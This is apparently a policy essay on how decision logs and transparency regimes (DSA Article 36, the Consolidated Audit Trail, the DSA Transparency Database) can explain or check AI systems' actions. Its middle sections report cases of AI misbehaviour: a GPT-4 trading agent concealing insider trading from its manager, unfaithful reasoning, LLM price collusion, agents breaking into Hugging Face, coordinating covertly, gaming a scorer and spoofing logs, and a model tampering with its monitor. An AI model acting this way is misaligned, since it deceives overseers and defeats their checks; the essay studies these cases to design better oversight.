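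The Commission has also been preparing a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol", which it announced on 12 November 2025 as part of its European Democracy Shield package. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, describes the protocol as a way for authorities to coordinate when someone manipulates information on a large scale or across borders. Jahangir (2025), in *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*, criticised the whole package for relying on voluntary measures.

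A year later the protocol was still unfinished. On 19 November 2026 the Board discussed its development, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026). (It is separate from a voluntary framework for terrorist attacks and similar crises, which ministers, police and companies revised in March 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU outlines tough measures on terrorism-linked online threats to minors* reports.)

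If the new protocol is a voluntary crisis protocol under Article 48 of the Act, weaker safeguards will apply. The Commission need only "aim to ensure" that such a protocol sets out when it starts, how long it lasts, how it protects fundamental rights and how participants will report publicly afterwards.

### How much discretion Article 36 leaves

EU negotiators added Article 36 late in the negotiations, in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The following month, 38 civil society groups protested that the draft would let the Commission "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency" and keep its measures in place for years. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* compares their complaints with the final text, which added the requirement for a Board recommendation and the three-month limit.

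The analysis finds that the Commission still has wide discretion. The article defines a crisis in one sentence and doesn't say when a threat becomes serious. The Act's introductory text lists armed conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics, and mentions emerging conflicts, so the Commission could act before a crisis has fully developed. Its suggested measures include "adapting content moderation processes", which could mean almost anything. Platforms formally choose their measures, but the Commission monitors those measures, can open a dialogue about them and can order a review. A platform may therefore find it easier to do what the Commission seems to want.

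Defenders can point out that the actions must be strictly necessary, justified and proportionate, and that the Commission must publish its decision. A platform, journalist or member of Parliament could therefore read the Commission's reasons within days and challenge them. Neither the eight leaders in Congress nor the public had a comparable opportunity with the surveillance programme of 2003.

This answers the charge of secrecy well, but the charge of discretion only partly. The published decision would show what the Commission required, while the Commission would receive the details of what each platform did. An order to "limit the spread of false claims about the attack" could be public while the list of demoted claims was not. The text also doesn't expressly limit the Commission to one extension of a decision. Until the Commission uses the power, nobody can tell how strictly the courts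 would read "necessary".

### Secret facts and secret rules

Manes (2018) argues in *Secret Law* that a government may withhold facts about an operation more readily than the rules that govern it. People accept that a judge may seal a particular search warrant, Manes observes, but nobody would accept secrecy for the law that says when the police may search.

Manes counts as law any general rule that officials regard as binding, whatever its title. Such a rule is secret if the public can't read it, even if Congress and the courts can. For example, the US government long withheld the criteria for its No-Fly List, so people who could not board a plane did not know what they would have to disprove. Secret rules also make people avoid lawful acts that might attract attention and prevent voters from judging what officials do in their name.

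Governments answer that publishing the rules would reveal the operation or help people evade it. Manes accepts this in some cases but thinks it "proves too much", because publishing almost any rule helps someone evade it. Nearly every US police force publishes its policy on the use of force, though criminals could study it. Secrecy is justified only if the activity is especially easy to evade, knowing the rule actually makes evasion easier, and the evasion threatens the government's ability to do the job at all.

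How much a disclosure reveals also depends on its level of detail. The US government refused for years to publish its rules on handling Americans' messages that it collected while spying on foreigners. After Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, it released the rules with some passages blacked out. The rules mostly described protections for Americans and revealed little about whom the agencies were watching or how.

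For the invented fund, this argument seems to conflict with the evidence from central banks, which suggested sealing the agent's decision rule for as long as the agent uses it. But the agent works under rules at several levels. The fund's statute allows it to buy bonds when trading is disorderly. The agent's instruction is to stop when trading returns to normal. A more exact setting might start purchases after a 2% fall in half an hour, and for this operation the agent pays no more than 96.50.

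The price limit applies to one operation, so it resembles the name in a sealed warrant. The 2% trigger is harder to classify because it is a general rule that the agent will apply in every panic. It binds the agent more tightly than most rules bind officials, who can use their judgement in an odd case. It therefore counts, or very nearly counts, as law in Manes's sense.

It also meets the three conditions for secrecy, because a large bondholder who knew the trigger could set it off deliberately, and a few such trades could use up the fund's money. The statute and the instruction meet none of them, since knowing that the fund buys in disorderly markets doesn't tell anyone how to trigger the purchases. So Manes's distinction holds if "rule" means the purpose, the legal limits, the overall cap and the person who must approve the agent's use, but it doesn't hold for exact thresholds, which work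 like facts about the operation even though they are general.

The argument applies more strongly to the platform than to the fund. Sellers don't have to obey the fund's trigger, but the platform's rule affects what people can effectively say. If authors know only that an AI sometimes demotes posts about the bond market, cautious ones will stop writing about it, including those who would have corrected the rumour. The platform should publish that it demotes claims a named authority has denied, and seal only the phrases and scores used to detect them. Manes writes about governments, and a private platform has more freedom to set its own rules, but the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish their terms and main ranking criteria.

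Publishing the rules that govern a learning system may not let people predict what it will do. Manes cites an argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Hafetz that some secret law consists of vague standards, so there is no detailed rule to disclose. A neural network that decides when to buy may likewise contain no 2% trigger that anyone could write down. If people still can't predict the agent after the fund publishes the statute and the instruction, the fund should at least publish the hard limits that ordinary software enforces around the model, or their general form if the exact numbers are exploitable.

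### The three regimes compared

| | Derogation notices | Covert-action findings | Article 36 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the authority or platform record? | The measures and the reasons; the ICCPR also requires the suspended provisions | The purpose, the agencies involved and any use of outsiders | The Commission's decision; each platform's measures and their effects |
| Who learns of the measure? | Other governments and, through published notices, everyone | Two committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary cases | The platform, the Board and the public |
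| When? | "Immediately" under the ICCPR; no deadline in the European convention | Normally before the action; otherwise "in a timely fashion" | "Without undue delay"; Parliament gets a report three months after the crisis |
| Who can see the rest? | A court or UN committee that hears a complaint | The full committees, after 180 days unless the president gives reasons | The Commission, which can demand more information |

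The features with the best record are those that have consequences for an authority that ignores them. European judges have refused to apply derogations that a government did not file or drew too narrowly, and committees with influence over funding have limited covert action. Most of the ten European governments that derogated during the pandemic also reported when their measures ended. Requirements that use words such as "immediately" and "timely" have a poor record. Article 36 contains the clearest duty to publish, but it has no track record.

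In each regime, the authority that must give notice also has much control over whether the duty applies. A government can decide that its lockdown is not a derogation, a president can treat an operation as traditional military activity, and the Commission can ask platforms to act voluntarily. A rule for AI systems could avoid this by making the act itself trigger the duty. The fund's duty to make its announcement would begin with the agent's first order, whether or not anyone had declared an emergency, and the platform's duty to give notices would begin with the first post it demoted, whether or not an authority had requested the demotion.

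## Whether a log shows why an AI system acted

Supporters of decision records expect them to help explain why an AI system acted. Critics reply that a log contains only the system's actions and whatever explanation the system gave for them. Suppose the stabilisation fund's agent wrote a sentence before each order, and before order 391 it wrote, "Buying because the price has fallen 2.1% in 30 minutes." The fund's managers would want to know whether that was the real reason for the order.

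Whether a log shows why an AI system acted depends on three things. The log has to be complete, so it must include the false rumour if the agent read it. It has to be unaltered, which a published code can help to prove. And the sentence explaining the order has to describe what really led to it, which it may fail to do even in a complete and unaltered log. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what really led to the action, and plausible if it only sounds convincing.

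### A trading agent that gave its manager another reason

In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, showed how far a trading agent's explanation can differ from the actual cause of its actions. Its researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, manage a simulated portfolio for an invented firm. The agent received messages that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

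GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those runs, it gave its manager a different reason for the trade, such as market trends. The researchers had not told it to use the tip or to hide it.

The experiment is old, and the researchers built the scenario to tempt the model, so the rates don't show how often real trading agents behave this way. But it does show which records would help an investigator. A log containing only GPT-4's report to the manager would have been misleading. GPT-4 weighed the tip in a private scratchpad before trading, and logging the scratchpad would have exposed this. The incoming messages would have been better evidence still, because the tip arrived just before the trade whatever GPT-4 wrote about it.

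AFM has a similar concern about compliance reports written by language models. It cites research in which models under pressure left out relevant details, rationalised questionable actions or played down risks, while still appearing helpful.

### Does written reasoning match behaviour?

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that reasoning were always faithful, a firm could simply store it to show why the system acted. One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint in a question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models often mentioned such hints in less than 20% of the cases where they used them.

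Lee and Park's own experiment is closer to a market. Two or three copies of the same language model each run a firm and set its price for 300 rounds. In the version with two firms, competition would bring the price to about 1.47, while a perfect cartel would charge about 1.92. They measure collusion by profits:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

Here *π* is the firms' average profit, *π*ᴺ is what they would earn by competing, and *π*ᴹ is what a perfect cartel would earn. A score of 0 means ordinary competition, 1 means a perfect cartel, and a negative score means a price war.

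Lee and Park then compared the influences that each agent mentioned with those found in its behaviour. In the two-firm case, another language model read the reasoning and listed the claimed causes, such as "my rival's price affects my price". Statistical tests on the recorded prices and profits showed which of these variables helped to predict one another. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the two lists match. The table shows five of the nine models.

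| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Match between claimed and measured influences, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Of the nine models, GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately, but it earned more than it could have under competition. An accurate account of a decision is therefore not evidence that the decision was proper. In the two-firm results, there was no reliable link between collusion and accuracy across the nine models (rank correlation −0.30, p = 0.43), though nine models are too few to rule out a link.

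Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. Their full title makes the stronger claim that reading it cannot detect collusion, but their own results partly contradict this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, wrote openly about cooperating and then priced accordingly. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator who read that reasoning could have identified the coordination. However, the regulator would have difficulty knowing which agent's reasoning to read.

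The statistical tests also work less well once prices settle, because there is little movement to analyse, even if each agent would retaliate against a price cut. In one run with three firms, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents all mentioned watching one another, but the tests found only one of the six possible links. The reasoning may have been false, or the prices may just have stopped moving. Each model had only six runs with three firms, the results varied widely, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

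In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. If this trend continues, stored reasoning will become less useful as evidence, though stored inputs and orders will not. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that explanations can help auditors, but that explanations which do not reflect how a system reached its decision may make people trust it too much.

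### Cartel profits without an agreement

Some trading systems write no reasoning. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learn by trial and error. The traders eventually earned profits well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

In the main simulations, two informed traders know an asset's true value in each round. Others trade at random or buy whenever the price falls below its usual level, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the orders. The more the informed traders buy, the closer the price gets to the true value and the less they earn on each unit, so both would earn more if they both bought less.

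An invented example shows the temptation. It uses the model's formulas but leaves out the random orders. The asset usually sells for 100 but is worth 112 today, and each unit the two traders buy raises the price by 0.01.

| | Units each trader buys | Price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 108.00 | 1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 106.00 | 1,800 |
| One holds back and the other doesn't | 300 and 450 | 107.50 | 1,350 and 2,025 |

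In a single round, a trader earns the most by buying 450 units while the other trader holds back. The traders can therefore keep holding back only if something deters them from buying more, or if they never learn that buying more would earn them more.

The simulated traders use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. It usually chooses the order with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random, especially early on. After each round it updates the score of the order it chose:

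new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best score in the next situation)

In the main simulations, *α* is 0.01, so each new result counts for 1% of the score. *ρ* is 0.95, so future profits count slightly less than present ones. A situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. With the price and order steps that Dou and colleagues used, each trader's table contains 46,500 scores.

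When there was little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the traders learned to punish each other. Once the traders had finished learning, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price. A small disturbance didn't change how they traded. After a larger one, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cut their profits, and then held back again. On average they earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which was three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers stopped the traders from seeing the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

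When there was a lot of random trading, the traders ignored such disturbances but still avoided large orders. A large order that did badly by chance during training got a low score, so the trader stopped trying it and never learned that it was usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

These simple algorithms needed about 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle down, and they all used the same settings in the main tests. Dou and colleagues present the simulations as a proof of concept, so the 10% is not an estimate for real markets. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. Whether there was an agreement matters for deciding if anyone has broken the law, but other investors lose either way. In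 the example, someone who sells to the traders gets 106 instead of 108 for an asset worth 112.

### Why supervisors need joined records

In the example, one trader's log would show that the trader bought 300 units at 106, expected them to be worth 112 and made 1,800. A cautious trader might do the same. The log could even include all 46,500 scores and the complete and true reason for the order, which is that 300 units had the highest score, and still contain nothing about the other trader.

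A supervisor who joined the two logs on a common clock would see more. Both traders hold back, become aggressive after the same price disturbance, and stop about two rounds later. This is still not proof, because two cautious traders could react to the same event. Dou and colleagues found the cause experimentally by disturbing the price and hiding it from the traders. A supervisor should not do this in a live market, but could ask firms to run copies of their algorithms together in a simulator.

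In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein argues that regulators have focused on the technology and need to understand how algorithms in the same market affect one another. The AFM also advises supervisors to examine how models interact, not just individual strategies. The US Consolidated Audit Trail already links orders across brokers, but it does not include the information each algorithm received.

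Supervisors would also benefit from knowing which firms use the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents that share a model or learned from similar data may make the same mistakes at the same time. A supervisor who could see the model versions behind a burst of selling would know whether ten firms had reached the same view separately or had all used one supplier's model. In the simulations, similar algorithms made collusion easier but were not essential to it.

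Joined records would help less against artificial stupidity, because the traders do not punish each other, leaving no pattern of retaliation to find. Instead, each algorithm learned to avoid large orders during training. An investigator would need the training history or would have to compare the traders' profits with those expected under competition. Lee and Park also recommend testing market outcomes, but note that such tests may not show which agent is responsible.

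### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

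The investigators had transcripts of the agents' work and the messages the agents had sent one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. As with the trading logs, a single agent's transcript could not have shown the scale of the operation.

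Some agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. To identify spoofed transcripts, an investigator needs a record that the agents cannot write to, such as a separate log of network traffic.

The investigators inferred that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The cause of that behaviour is harder to establish. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to determine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators can't answer these questions from transcripts of the incident, because the questions concern earlier training and situations that never occurred.

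OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could report. Greenblatt writes that the company defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, though the web version of the report gives 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders have to trust the investigators on this, which is still better than having to trust the company.

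In the other incident, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. For about two months, the company did not act on any records the agent had left. People can use a log to answer questions about an act only if they know to look and the log still exists when they do.

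The affected organisation may also hold useful records. Medicare's access logs, for example, could help confirm which files the agent opened, without relying on the agent or OpenAI. In the July case, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

### How an audit trail thins out

OpenAI's investigators had transcripts in words, but AFM describes how trading models that keep adapting can leave much less evidence of why they acted. With a traditional algorithm, an investigator can often trace an order to a few fixed rules. An adaptive model has no fixed path from input to order, because its orders depend on many signals and on learned values that change. An explanation that was right in March may therefore be wrong in April.

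The system's inputs can also be unreliable, because data feeds and suppliers lose detail or because someone has planted false data. AFM notes that planted data makes it harder to show why the model produced a given result. Even a complete, unaltered log may then attribute an order to a price fall that never happened.

Language models can also spoil the records that firms make afterwards. If a firm uses one to draft its reports to the supervisor and some trade data is missing, the model may fill the gap with a believable but false detail, which then enters the supervisor's database as fact. AFM calls this "polluted regulatory data". It doesn't measure how often any of this happens, so its account is a warning about what to check.

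AFM also describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then concealed what it had done and tried to change the code that monitored it. This study and the July attempts to tamper with logs strengthen the case for having separate software write the log.

### What replay can add

If the fund has kept the inputs and the model version, it can rerun order 391 without the rumour. But the agent may act differently each time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows*, Yiannis Antoniou, who runs the AI consultancy Lydatum, says firms can audit a particular run of an agent but can't guarantee that the agent would do the same again. He doubts that anyone can solve this completely.

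The fund should therefore repeat the decision many times. Suppose the agent buys in 90 of 100 reruns with the rumour and in 40 of 100 without it. The rumour raises the chance of buying by about 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. If those rates are right, at most 40 of the 90 purchases would have happened anyway, so the rumour caused at least 50 of them, or 56%. The fund would have good evidence that the rumour influences its agent, but it couldn't be certain that the rumour caused order 391.

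This also affects the spot checks suggested earlier, in which a supervisor picks past orders and asks the firm to rerun them. An honest firm could fail if the supervisor expected an identical order. The supervisor should instead ask for several reruns of each order and check whether the original order is a typical result.

Replaying all 40 minutes would be much harder. If the agent had bought less after 14:12, later prices would have been different, and no record of those prices exists. The fund would need a simulated market that included other traders' reactions.

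Agents may also behave differently in a test. AFM notes that models sometimes comply because they detect an evaluation. Lee and Park suggest testing agents with hypothetical moves by competitors, but warn that this may fail if an agent detects the test. Good results in a replay are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones.

| Question about order 391 | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and when? | The log, checked against the exchange's records |
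| Which version acted, and under which limits? | The log, if the supplier reports every change to the model |
| What did the agent read? | The log, if it contains the text as the agent received it |
| Did the rumour affect the decision? | Many reruns, with and without the rumour |
| Would a rumour have the same effect in another panic? | Tests in new simulated panics |
| Did the agent coordinate with other algorithms? | Joined records, then simulations with copies of those algorithms |
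| How did the agent come to behave this way? | The training history, and experiments with earlier versions |

The fund could use what the agent wrote about the 2.1% fall to decide which rerun to try first, but none of these answers should depend on what the agent wrote.

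## Whether supervisors and the public use the records, and at what cost

A log can explain an act or deter the next one only if somebody reads it. Supporters of large archives say that operators behave better when they know outsiders can check their actions, and that investigations go much faster when the data is already in one place. Critics say that supervisors collect far more than they read, that others pay for it, and that hackers can steal whatever an archive holds. The United States has built a huge archive of trading records, and the EU has built a public archive of moderation decisions, so there is some evidence on both sides.

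### Five months to explain one afternoon

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and had recovered most of the loss about half an hour later. The SEC and the CFTC published their joint account of the flash crash on 30 September, nearly five months later. They found that a fund company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

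The futures traded on one exchange, but shares traded on many, and no database held all the orders. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators had separate order records for different markets. They could also ask brokers for customers' names through a system called electronic blue sheets, but that system contained only completed trades. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error.

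Twenty days after the 2010 flash crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). A proposal like that takes longer than 20 days to write, so the crash probably sped up an existing plan. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' design in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully working in July 2024. Regulators still couldn't fully reconstruct a similar crash from CAT records alone, because the CAT does not cover futures.

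Having the data is also not enough. In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders in the same futures on the day of the crash, intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The futures exchange had records of his orders all along, but the official 2010 account did not mention him. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

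### The price of the Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to process about 14.6 trillion records a year and cost about $55.8 million a year to run. It took in 154 trillion in 2024, and the exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Price quotes for options grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The volume was more than ten times the estimate, and the budget was more than four times. The budget works out at about $1.60 per million records, less than half the $3.80 the SEC had expected. The critics are right that the total is far too high by the original standard, but the main reason seems to be the growth in automated quoting. Trading by AI agents could add to that growth.

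*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the brokers' association SIFMA, makes a stronger complaint, that brokers pay most of the bill but have no say in how the system runs, while the SEC benefits most and has no incentive to control the cost. SIFMA speaks for the firms that pay, but the problem it describes is real. A supervisor that could demand decision records from AI operators at no cost to itself would have little reason to ask for fewer.

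Industry pressure has helped lower the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Earlier savings cut the 2025 budget to $188 million, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, and the exchanges approved about $156 million for 2026. In March 2026 the SEC allowed further changes, which it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)). The exchanges may now delete data older than three years and take longer to process new data (RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026)).

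The CAT's opponents have also gone to court. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan in a case brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group. The court put its ruling on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025)). The SEC issued a new funding order on 16 March 2026, and by 24 March that order faced another challenge. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. In February 2026 the judge paused that case until July.

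The CAT's benefits are much harder to measure than its cost. It is the only source of orders and cancellations across all the share and options markets available to US regulators, who use it to investigate spoofing. In December 2022 the SEC charged two men over an alleged front-running scheme worth $47 million, and said CAT data had helped its staff uncover the trades. One case cannot justify a budget of this size. In its 2026 release, the SEC asked whether it should publish how many officials use the CAT and for what purposes. That information would improve the debate, but it would not measure how much manipulation the CAT had deterred.

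### Taking names out of the archive

The original CAT plan would have stored customers' personal details with their trades. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it let them leave out the names, addresses and years of birth of individual US customers. A January 2026 order made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to erase what they had already collected. FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* puts the savings at $7 million to $9 million.

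Each customer still has a code, so an official can follow one person's trades across several brokers without knowing the person's name. To get the name, the official has to ask a broker, usually through the old blue-sheet system, and the broker has ten business days to answer. That delay rarely matters in a fraud investigation, but an answer that slow would be useless during a panic.

The change protects millions of people who will never be under investigation, but it also sends more requests through the older blue-sheet system, which may be less secure. One commenter told the SEC that a single blue-sheet reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. Removing data from one archive does little for privacy if officials then receive the same data in bulk through a less secure system.

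### Billions of entries about moderation

When a platform in the EU sends a user a statement of reasons, it must also send a copy without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted about 1.49 billion statements in its first 100 days. More than two-thirds came from Google Shopping. The researchers studied all 353.12 million from the eight largest social platforms.

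*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covers 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and also includes those from shops and app stores. Platforms attributed 99.8% of the decisions to their own terms and 0.2% to illegal content. Only eight of the database's 33 content fields were always mandatory. There was no field for explaining how to appeal, although the law requires the statement to include this.

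Platforms mostly left the optional fields blank. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, covered 1.58 billion statements that the same eight social platforms submitted for March to October 2024. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. Even in the mandatory field for the type of violation, platforms chose a vague category, "scope of platform service", in about 41% of cases on average, down from about 43% a year earlier.

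This vagueness limited what the researchers could learn. They looked for changes in platforms' moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and found no clear change in the number or speed of decisions. Either the platforms had done little new, or they had taken measures that do not produce statements of reasons. The researchers then examined eight unusual spikes and could link only one to the elections, because LinkedIn had labelled the comments it acted against that day as harmful to civic discourse or elections.

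The database also differs sharply from the platforms' own transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared those reports with the database's first 100 days, which began on 25 September 2023. The periods covered by the two sources overlap by less than a week for Meta and TikTok and by less than four weeks for X, so changes over time may explain part of the differences.

| Platform | Automation according to the database | Automation according to the platform's own report |
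|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 95% of removals | 45% of removals, excluding advertisements |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions; 99% partly automated | 94% of removed content |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions; 93% partly automated | 98% of removed content |
| X | None | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |

Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram may reflect a different definition. The company has people check the accuracy of its systems, so it may call the systems' decisions partly automated. X's figures are harder to explain. X reported about 2.05 million actions over 54 days but sent the database only 466,400 statements in 100 days. It also claimed that people had made every decision, always on the day the content appeared. When Tessa and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from late 2024, X still reported purely manual moderation with no delay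 in 99% of its statements.

Outside researchers found the inconsistencies, so the public did use these records. Before the database existed, outsiders had only totals covering six months or more and could not have compared individual decisions. But publicity alone didn't make X correct its entries.

The invented platform's 2,100 demotions would be almost impossible to notice in this archive, because the eight social platforms submitted an average of about 6.4 million statements a day in 2024. The database gives the date of a restriction but not the minute, so an outsider could not tell that the demotions all fell within a 40-minute panic unless the platform said so in the free text.

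The database may also be a poor guide to what users receive. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked 25 real entries, one per platform, against ten questions that a decision record should answer. It does not fault the database for gaps caused by omitting personal data, and it did not examine the statements platforms sent to users, which may be fuller. A supervisor who wants to know whether users get proper reasons should therefore ask for a sample of those statements.

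### Reports in a common format

Platforms in the EU must also publish periodic reports on their moderation. These used to vary so much in format and reporting period that readers could hardly compare them. Since 1 July 2025, an EU regulation has prescribed one template for all of them (European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*). According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, very large platforms report on January to June by the end of August, and on July to December by the end of February. Smaller services report once a year. The first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026.

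Two weeks before that deadline, a presentation at a conference on the DSA described the existing reports as hard to find, hard to read and inconsistent. Cnam's *Hack the DSA* (2026) warned of "cosmetic compliance", in which companies complete the paperwork without making anyone safer.

The template has solved only part of the problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) examined eight platforms and found significant failures to follow the instructions at all of them, in both the new reports and the database. The format was mostly clear, but platforms often ignored it. They also interpreted the obligations differently, so the same column could mean different things in two reports. A standard for AI logs could fail similarly if it required a "human approval" field without specifying whether approving a whole operation counts as approving each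 order.

### The journalist who asked for X's risk report

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, such as disinformation, and to report on them every year. The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist asked to read it twelve days later.

The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also to protect an investigation into X that it had opened in December 2023. It relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure, which means that it refused access to a whole category of documents without assessing what this one contained. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* sets out the Commission's reasons:

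- The report belonged to an investigation file. EU courts have accepted the same presumption for files on mergers and state aid.
- The DSA gives access to the file only to the parties concerned and binds the Commission to professional secrecy. Platforms and informants might stop cooperating if they could not rely on this.
- Public reactions could interfere with the investigation and with the independent audit that was then under way.
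- The DSA already sets a timetable for publication and lets platforms remove confidential information first.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, rejected the presumption. Merger files are private by design, but the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports whether or not there is an investigation, so those reports cannot be entirely confidential. The timetable sets a deadline for publication but does not forbid earlier release. The Commission had also published its preliminary findings against X before the audit was finished, so it is difficult to see how releasing part of the report would have disturbed the auditors.

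On 3 November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report individually, including the parts that X had blacked out. The Commission did not, and on 7 May 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case and confirmed the finding, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act. As of November 2025, the EU's General Court was hearing challenges to newer Commission rules that extend the presumption to documents in DSA procedures.

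The Commission's concern about timing was reasonable, because EU legislators had deliberately given platforms until three months after the audit. That concern justified consulting X and perhaps waiting, but not refusing to assess the document at all.

X published its report on 27 November 2024, the last permitted day and 14 months after the journalist's request. The fixed deadline worked, but X chose what to black out, and the journalist said key parts were missing. The Commission says it checks such redactions, but it has not shared its assessment of X's. If the stabilisation fund could black out parts of its sealed record on the day of release, it could publish on time and still hide the worst entries. To prevent this, an overseer would have to approve each redaction and publish the reasons.

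Meanwhile, the supervisor had used the report. The Commission opened its investigation three months after receiving it, partly because it thought X had failed to assess some risks properly.

### What researchers may see

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access that ordinary readers do not have. Under Article 40(12), researchers who study risks to the EU, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a very large platform directly for data that is already public on it, such as posts and share counts. They must meet conditions on independence, funding and data security.

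Article 40(4) covers internal data. A researcher from a research organisation applies to the national regulator where the platform is based, explaining why the project needs the data and how the team will protect it. If the regulator approves, it tells the platform to provide access. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules have applied only since 29 October 2025, so there is little experience with them yet.

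For the invented platform, Article 40(12) might let a researcher collect the 2,100 posts and see how widely people shared them. The data would not show which posts the AI had demoted or what scores it gave them. A researcher could request that information under Article 40(4), but the answer would come long after the panic.

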